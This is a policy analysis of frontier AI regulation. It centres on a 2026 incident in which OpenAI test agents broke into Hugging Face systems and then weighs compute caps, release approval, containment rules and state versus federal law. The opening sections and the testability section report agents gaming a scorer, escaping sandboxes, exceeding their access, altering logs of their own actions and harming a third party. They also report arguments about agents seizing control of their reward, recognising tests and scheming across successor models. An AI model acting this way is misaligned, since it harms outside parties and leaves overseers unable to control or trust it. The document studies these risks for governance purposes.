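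The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that much of this happened within 13 hours. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Others got into customer accounts at two more companies, and inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials.

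The agents had no instructions to attack anyone. Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment.

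| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 to 7 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, makes repairs and resumes the tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
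| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 and 20 | Another alarm leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and inference with the main model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family, so it had not initially identified everything it needed to shut down.

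In August OpenAI slowed its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes this as a pause in frontier training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also slowed down because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety policy defines as critical.

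The incident was one of several. KQED reports that a day before OpenAI disclosed it, the company announced that it had paused a different unreleased model after an escape from a test environment. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. On September 20, another OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and the company paused training again (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

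### What each kind of rule would have changed

A ceiling on training compute would have prevented the attack if it had been low enough to forbid the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, although OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model. To be confident of preventing such incidents, a government would have to set the ceiling below the compute used to train models that companies already sell. A threshold that only triggers duties would have allowed the training.

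Requiring approval before release would have changed almost nothing, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model and would not have applied. Approval regimes also depend on tests like the one that went wrong, in which models run without their safeguards. A law that requires more of these tests will create more opportunities for accidents unless it also regulates how companies run them, as the FDA does for drugs by reviewing trial plans.

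Even a rule on tests would apply too late if it covered only finished models. The agents that first reached the internet in May were in training runs, where models practise tasks on real computers. The September escape also came from a training environment.

A rule on containment would address the cause most directly. It could require companies to test dangerous abilities behind several independent barriers, much as biosafety rules require sealed rooms for some pathogens, and to have monitoring that stops a test automatically. But some tests need software or data from outside, which is why OpenAI had provided a connection, and each connection is a possible way out for the model.

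OpenAI had at least two chances to stop. On June 27 the on-call staff could have halted the evaluation, and on July 7 the company could have waited longer before resuming. A law requiring companies to stop after such an alarm and get independent approval before restarting might have prevented the attack. But the agents later used a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so an independent reviewer might also have approved the restart.

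A duty to report near misses would also have given outsiders some warning. On May 26, agents first got onto the internet by exploiting a flaw, and an OpenAI team noticed around that time. A regulator would have heard by about June 10 under a 15-day deadline, a month before the break-in, or before the end of May under a 72-hour deadline. Someone at the regulator would still have had to recognize that a report about agents leaving each other notes was important, and OpenAI's own responders did not recognize this.

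An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have halted the model, but OpenAI began shutting it down as soon as it discovered what had happened, so faster detection would have helped more than stronger powers to intervene.

### Theft, insiders, power and successors

The same four kinds of rule apply differently to the other routes to harm.

| Route | Training limit | Duty on internal deployment | Security rule | Pre-release approval |
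|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape in training or tests | Prevents it only for models above the limit | Helps if it covers training and tests | Most direct protection | Too late |
| Theft of weights | Leaves less to steal | Limits who can reach the weights | Most direct protection | Does not stop the thief |
| Misuse by insiders | Leaves less to misuse | Most direct protection | Makes copying harder | No effect |
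| Concentration of power | Limits what anyone can hold | Can reveal what a company has | Little effect | Could make it worse |
| Building successors | Limits their size | Can require checks on the model's work | Limits what the model can alter | Applies only once a successor is ready for sale |

An internal model can be a better target for theft than a released one, because it may be more capable and lack safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the protections it needs, which include computers with no internet connection, tight limits on access, hardware that makes weights difficult to extract, and checks on staff and suppliers. Limiting the rate of outgoing data also helps. At 10 megabits per second, copying 800 gigabytes of weights takes more than a week instead of minutes, so someone may notice before the copying finishes.

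These measures cost money and slow research, so a company that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. A theft may also harm people with no connection to either company. Both are reasons to set a legal minimum, since competition will not produce one. The July incident also suggests that the protections need to be stronger than companies assumed. If OpenAI's agents could gain administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems while trying to pass a test, a spy with similar agents might do at least as well.

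**Misuse by insiders.** Companies often keep research versions of a model that comply with any request. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could use such a version to cause harm, or cause it by accident with a badly written instruction. Security against outsiders doesn't prevent this, just as laboratory locks did not stop Bruce Ivins, whose job gave him access to anthrax. A company can record what staff ask the model to do, require two people to approve dangerous uses, and give the unrestricted version only to those who need it.

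**Concentration of power.** *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how a company might gain power without outsiders noticing. The company would use its best model to do AI research, pull ahead of its rivals, and then release less so that they couldn't learn from its products. It might eventually have enough economic or political power to threaten democratic institutions. This is a forecast, and the leading companies still earn money by selling access to their models, but the most capable model in the July tests was an OpenAI model that the company was not selling.

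Requiring approval for release could make pre-release harm worse, because the developer of a rejected model could keep using it while nobody else had anything comparable. If developers had to report their models, a government would at least know that the model exists, but a government with sole access to that information, or to the model itself, could abuse it too.

AI already does much of the work of making AI. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A scheming model that helped train its successors or check their safety could pass those goals on, and each generation would have more access than the last. A compute ceiling would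 limit the successors' size but wouldn't stop a model from tampering with them. Companies would have to check the model's work in a way the model can't influence.

### Can the most dangerous agents be tested at all?

All rules based on testing depend on a test being able to reveal the danger without causing it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that this will be impossible for some future systems, and that governments should therefore forbid developers to build them.

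Their argument concerns long-term planning agents, which choose the plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible. Because people control the reward and may withhold it, a sufficiently capable agent could expect more reward if it took control of the process that supplies it and stopped anyone from interfering. Lead author Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley, said on a Center for AI Policy podcast in 2024 that the conclusion also assumes the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, can experiment with its own reward without losing much, and has some way to win.

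A developer can test whether such an agent would seize control by giving it a real or a fake opportunity to do so. If the opportunity is real and the agent takes it, the test itself causes the disaster. A fake opportunity works only while the agent is fooled, because an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until people trust it. Cohen warned that years of successful tests on weaker agents would not show how the first agent to recognise the test would behave.

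Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should ban sufficiently capable agents of this type and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban if researchers found a way to show that an agent was safe, and he would exempt systems that only imitate people. He has also proposed a design that might be safe, in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens.

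The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. While trying to get a high score, agents tried to interfere with the scoring, altered records of their own actions, and harmed a third party during the test. But they did not try to take power, and OpenAI could shut them down within days. The test also revealed their behaviour, though it harmed Hugging Face. For models this capable, better containment may be enough.

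Some critics call the whole argument speculation. Cohen replies that they rarely say which step is wrong. He conceded in 2024 that chatbots got their strength from imitating human text and that their reinforcement learning was still weak. Developers have relied on reinforcement learning much more since then, so this is now less reassuring.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes keeping pre-release tests and making them compulsory. Agents would be examined under hostile conditions to see whether they remain controllable, much as regulators crash-test cars. The comparison works for today's agents because they can be contained well enough to fail a test safely. But unlike a car, an agent may be able to recognise that it is being tested, and the proposal doesn't explain how to deal with that.

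Deciding which agents a ban should cover is also hard. Cohen suggested listing dangerous abilities and estimating the training compute needed to produce them. He was unsure whether the safe limit would be 10^20-something operations or 10^30-something, and accepted that any workable rule would forbid some harmless systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that training compute is a misleading measure for agents that do much of their reasoning during inference, and proposes regulating them by how independently they operate. Independence is more closely related to the danger, but a regulator can measure it only after someone has built the agent.

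The case for requiring approval before building is therefore strong for an agent that could defeat its developer's attempts to stop it. Nobody knows how much training it would take to produce such an agent, and a government that waits for proof of the danger may not act until one has already escaped.

### What the law requires for internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 was in force during the incident. Incident reports under the law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and must include whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack. But at a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

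The attack was the kind of event the law covers, but it did too little harm. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Below that threshold, loss of control or theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so a company may not have to report a theft until someone has been hurt.

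One other category that might have applied covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did tamper with records of their actions, but Snow's office evidently did not think this was enough to qualify.

Kwon and Casper compared the rules on internal deployment in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, a set of detailed commitments companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. They found three gaps.

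| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but one duty applies only to "extensive" use | The same, for models with a link to New York | Probably, if the use is in the EU; no court has decided |
| What does the regulator receive? | Summaries of risk every quarter | The same, plus registration every two years | A general safety framework; a detailed report only for models on the market |
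| Who decides that a change needs a new assessment? | The company | The company | The company |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The first gap is that it is unclear what the rules cover. Both state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or the company's reliance on the results. A lawyer could argue either way about whether an evaluation with more than a thousand agents counts as extensive use.

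How EU law applies is even less certain. The AI Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", and a model built into such a system counts as on the market. Kwon and Casper think these rules would cover most internal deployment in the EU. But OpenAI's research model was being tested, so the Act's exemption for testing may apply. Constantin notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover that model.

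The developer's plans for release may matter too. In July OpenAI called the system a "pre-release model", according to KQED, but the August report says the company never intended to release it. If legal duties depend on whether a company plans to release a model, the company can influence those duties by how it describes its plans.

OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). The Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, so its part in the attack may have been reason enough to report. If a research model alone carried out a similar attack, a company would have a better excuse for not reporting it.

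The second gap is timing. A company may change an internal model every day by training it further or giving it new tools, with no release date to prompt a fresh assessment. The EU's code calls for a new assessment when changes have "materially undermined" the earlier case for safety, but the company makes that judgement and could treat each small change as unimportant. Quarterly summaries are also slow compared with the July events, when the agents reached the internet on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

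The third gap is that regulators learn about an internal model mainly from its owner, whereas customers, researchers and journalists can examine a public one. The state laws require summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither provides an independent way to check them. New York's register will show which companies to ask but not what models they have. California protects safety staff who report dangers, but the RAISE Act does not. The public will learn even less, because California's incident reports are exempt from records requests, and even lawmakers may get redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025).

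Even if the RAISE Act had been in force in July, its shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, which discovered the break-in before OpenAI did.

### Regulating conduct inside the laboratory

A government could let companies train models of any size but regulate what they do with them before release. This would address the causes of the July incident without giving up the benefits of larger models.

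Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for scheming before using it internally, restrict who can use it and for what, and set up a board to oversee these decisions. They also recommend that companies share the test results with selected officials and plan with governments for emergencies. A law could require most of these measures.

Kwon and Casper consider how a law might close the three gaps. It could base duties on what a system does, so that it would cover a model with access to sensitive systems whether its owner called the work research or operations. A limit on the total computing used for inference before a model is assessed would be easier to check but less closely tied to risk. Companies could keep continuous records for inspectors and hand over test data as well as summaries. A regulator could fine companies that break the rules in proportion to their revenue,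 or block their public releases until they complied. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

OpenAI has adopted some of these measures voluntarily. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Goryachev reports that it has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, citing its own incident. A legal duty would also cover OpenAI's competitors, and would remain if OpenAI lost interest in the measures.

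Conduct rules are harder to verify than a cap on chips, because inspectors need access to a company's systems, staff and secrets. Nuclear inspectors and drug regulators already work under confidentiality rules, so there are known ways to protect those secrets. However, a company could break conduct rules quickly by switching off a monitor or giving a model one more permission. Inspectors would have to be present all the time, or the monitoring would have to alert them when somebody disabled it.

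These rules also assume that a developer can contain its model if it tries hard enough. OpenAI's September escape came after the company had spent two months working on containment, with strong reason to avoid a second incident. It paused training both times. A law on conduct could require such a pause by forbidding a company to continue training a model that has escaped until an independent examiner agrees that the containment works. This would temporarily limit development at companies that lost control of their models, without limiting the size of other companies' models.

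## Who accepts which kind of rule, and at what cost

A company that obeys a rule on release keeps nearly everything it has built. It can continue training, use the model internally, and sell it once the regulator agrees. A limit on development prevents the company from building models it otherwise would have, and makes the world safer only if rivals stop too. Companies and governments have therefore accepted tests and audits much more readily than limits on training, although many people at the companies now say they might want such limits later.

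### When a development limit is worth keeping

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the choice to a game theory problem in which each side does better by breaking a deal, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. The table gives an example with invented payoffs, the company's first and its rival's second.

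| Company | Rival | No inspection | Inspectors catch two violations in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | Keeps it | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Breaks the limit | Keeps it | 4, 0 | 2, 0.7 |
| Keeps the limit | Breaks it | 0, 4 | 0.7, 2 |
| Breaks the limit | Breaks it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without inspection, the company gets 4 instead of 3 by breaking the limit if its rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival breaks it too. The rival reasons the same way, so both break the limit and get 1.

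Now suppose inspectors catch a violator in time with probability *q*, and the other side then resumes training, so that both end up with 1. Cheating on a rival that complies is worth

4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*.

Once the chance of detection, *q*, reaches one third, cheating is worth no more than the 3 from complying. If false alarms lead inspectors to end the deal one time in ten, complying is worth only 2.8, and *q* must reach 40 percent.

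Inspection does not guarantee cooperation, because a company that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too (1 instead of 0.7 in the last column). Each company therefore needs some reason to believe that the other will comply, such as inspections that begin before the limit takes effect.

The example also assumes that both sides would rather stop together than race. A government that expects to win the race, or doubts that AI is very dangerous, might value racing at 3.5. Even perfect inspection would then give it no reason to sign, because getting caught cheating would at worst lead to the race it wanted.

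A rule on release is easier to keep because a company that waits 30 days for approval loses a month's sales of one model but not its technical lead. Its rivals cannot release a model secretly, and a government can deter them from releasing early with a fine larger than the profit from doing so. The main exception is a company that publishes its model weights, because a ban on publication could end its business. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia and other large technology companies urged American policymakers not to ban open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because the people who run them need chips.

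### What developers offered in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and have some way to check one another. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought stopping alone would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was ahead.

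These conditions fit the payoff table. Anthropic noted that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and that whoever continues while the others pause "could inherit the lead". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found the proposal short on specifics. According to *What's Happening Now*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric timed for Anthropic's share offering.

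Marcus is right that the offer requires Anthropic to give up nothing until there is a way to verify a pause, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the conditions were met. Anthropic could make the offer more convincing by accepting inspectors before its rivals did, or by paying to develop the equipment inspectors need. It did promise research on verification.

On July 28, employees of several companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Pacing in this sense is a restriction on development.

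The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison recorded a later total of 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which takes the number of staff from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff | Senior signatories |
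|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8 percent | Chief executive Dario Amodei; chief science officer Jared Kaplan |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3 percent | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki; chief research officer Mark Chen |
| Google | 199 | 1.9 percent | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind |

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Mowshowitz pointed out that SpaceX's AI division was missing. The signatories are a small minority of the companies' employees, but they include several of the people who decide what the companies train.

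Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for this with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger because it did not mention that many experts fear human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that it was mild but thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement therefore shows broad support for building the means of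 verification, but is much weaker evidence of how many signatories would accept a particular limit.

### What the American and Chinese governments have accepted

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). A government that means this literally resembles the player who values racing at 3.5. Trump's later interest in joint guardrails with China suggests that his view is less fixed than the plan implies, but he has not proposed a limit on training.

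The Trump administration has preferred voluntary oversight. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions future laws only vaguely, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

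The voluntary safety accord that Trump and AI CEOs signed does not limit the size of training runs or require approval for releases. Trump endorsed a rapid expansion of data centres the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also created a task force, partly to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

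On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31 each company must hire an external auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) adds that the companies will by the same date publish a plan for technical safeguards, including cybersecurity and biosecurity safeguards, and will set up minimum internal controls by the end of January. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January.

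A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies have four weeks to choose their own auditors, and no licensing system yet exists to discourage them from choosing lenient ones. Still, auditors who get access to internal models could learn about dangers that a review before release would miss. Nobody will know how much access the companies allow until the work begins.

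China has supported human control of AI without offering to limit AI development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. Neither that document nor China's account of the Shenzhen talks proposes a ceiling on training. Fudan University's commentary *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treated Anthropic's June offer with suspicion because the company had reportedly filed to sell shares days earlier, at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. The commentary is not an official position, but Chinese officials have an obvious reason to share the suspicion.

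A freeze would leave American companies ahead. If China expects to catch up, a freeze would take away that chance, but if it expects American chip controls to leave it further behind, a freeze at today's gap looks much better. The United States has the opposite incentives, so each government may want a freeze mainly when the other does not.

### What limits on development would cost

The most obvious drawback is that useful technology is delayed or lost. AI that speeds up research could bring new medicines sooner, so people those medicines would have saved might die during a pause. The objection is stronger against a permanent ban, such as the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on superintelligence, because some benefits would never arrive.

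Supporters of a pause reply that the benefits can wait while a catastrophe may be irreversible. Suppose a year's pause delays treatments that would have saved a million people. If eight billion lives are at stake, the pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percent.

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that a pause would lower the chance at all. Anthropic itself warns that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. A pause that shifted the lead to such a developer would cause deaths in both ways.

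Existing models also have benefits that people have barely begun to use, which is why the MIRI draft treaty would keep current applications available. Anthropic reports that in its first weeks of wider use, its Mythos Preview model helped find more than ten thousand serious software flaws, faster than people could repair them. More capable models would be of limited use there until the repairs caught up. But current models may never be able to do some of the research that future ones could, so the losses from a long pause would grow each year.

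A credible limit on training AI would cause economic losses at once, and could make many households poorer before it prevented any harm. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth is in those shares. Some of that wealth might be a bubble that would burst anyway, but politicians who voted for the limit would still get the blame.

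**Surveillance.** Governments would need to know who owns powerful chips and, under a ban on research, what scientists are working on. In the United States, inspectors usually need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a business. The Supreme Court has made an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of a licence to run a large data centre. That condition would be much harder to defend for a person with a few chips at home, which is another reason a high ceiling restricts liberty less than a low one.

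**Free speech.** In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. In 1999 a three-judge appeal panel ruled that the source code of an encryption program was speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the constitutional question stayed open.

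No court has settled whether model weights count as speech. A cap on training compute would probably be the easiest AI rule to defend on free speech grounds, because it limits the amount of computing regardless of the ideas involved. A ban on publishing training methods would be much harder to defend. A ban on publishing weights falls between the two, so free speech is a problem for some rules on release as well as some on development.

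**Concentrated power.** Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, sees open weights as the main threat to frontier developers' profits. According to *What's Happening Now*, he expects that if those developers frighten the public enough, governments will forbid open weights and allow only "trusted developers" to operate. Willison notes that Anthropic denies ever having called for a ban on open weights.

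Garicano's worry applies more to licensing than to a ceiling. If a few companies have licences to build frontier models, the law protects them from competition. A ceiling that applies to everyone gives no company that privilege, and might allow smaller ones to catch up. But most proposals allow exceptions, and whoever grants them would have great power over which companies and kinds of research survive. Fixed criteria, published decisions and court appeals would reduce this danger, though an agency with secret evidence about a dangerous model could not publish everything.

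### What rules on release cost

A release rule also delays useful models. An early draft of Trump's June 2026 order asked developers for 90 days of access before release, and the final version cut this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Nolan reports that the June 2026 export controls kept two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market for several weeks.

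Companies can also gain influence over the officials who regulate them, which economists call regulatory capture. The companies hold most of the knowledge needed to review a frontier model, so regulators may come to rely on them for staff, tests and advice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that a new standards body evaluate models before their wide release, SiliconANGLE reports. Developers could favour the methods they already use if they helped write the body's tests.

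Secrecy makes capture harder to notice. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish his review framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

A release rule also widens the gap between the models that companies use and those that the public can use, because it delays only the public ones. If a company's effective compute (its computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows 15-fold a year, a 30-day review leaves the public model behind the company's own by a factor of 15^(30/365), or about 1.25. A 90-day review leaves it behind by a factor of nearly 2. If growth is 225-fold a year, the factors are about 1.6 and 3.8.

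The company can use that advantage to improve its next model, while outside researchers study an older one. Jeremy Howard, a researcher and advocate of open AI, has suggested instead that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research but let everyone else have access (post quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard's rule would narrow the gap, but it would also give access to people who want to misuse the model, and inspectors would have to check how the company's own researchers used it.

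He offered the idea partly to make a point about Anthropic, and does not want to slow AI research. But a regulator that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell could adopt part of the idea by also limiting what the developer may do with the model until the review is over. That would reduce the advantage of holding back a model, but it would also turn a rule on release into a partial restriction on development.

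### Which government regulates which stage

The line between development and deployment can also divide power between the federal government and the states. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. States could still regulate models once they are deployed, including their sale and use, and enforce general laws such as those on negligence. The restriction would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

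Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with a much broader proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The new draft was still contentious. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, a document from Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. LawAI recommended narrowing the draft.

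The line between development and deployment is hard to apply under the draft's definitions. Development includes everything a developer does to a model before deployment, even deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. A state could therefore regulate a model's sale but might not be able to require the safety test that should come first. It also could not make a special rule about containing models during training, the kind of rule most relevant to the Hugging Face incident.

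The draft leaves unclear whether states could regulate a company's internal use of a model. In the part that regulates frontier developers, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. The part about state laws refers only to making a model "available for use", without mentioning a third party. States could regulate internal use if giving a model to a company's own staff counts as making it available, but not otherwise, and a court would have to decide whether it does.

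The restriction on states also applied to any AI model, whereas the new federal safety duties applied only above 10^26 operations. For models below that threshold, states would have lost the power to regulate development, with no federal safety rule to replace state rules.

In one respect, though, the federal draft was stricter than the California law it would have displaced. It counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California officials decided was not serious enough under their law. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive safety reports and help enforce the federal audit rules.

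The same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The sponsors say it sets a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Obernolte). The bill divides authority by subject instead of by stage. California could probably keep its rule on training data, but its frontier safety law covers the subjects on which the sponsors want uniform rules. A state rule on containment would be a harder case, because a judge might see it as a separate safety requirement or as another way of regulating catastrophic risk.
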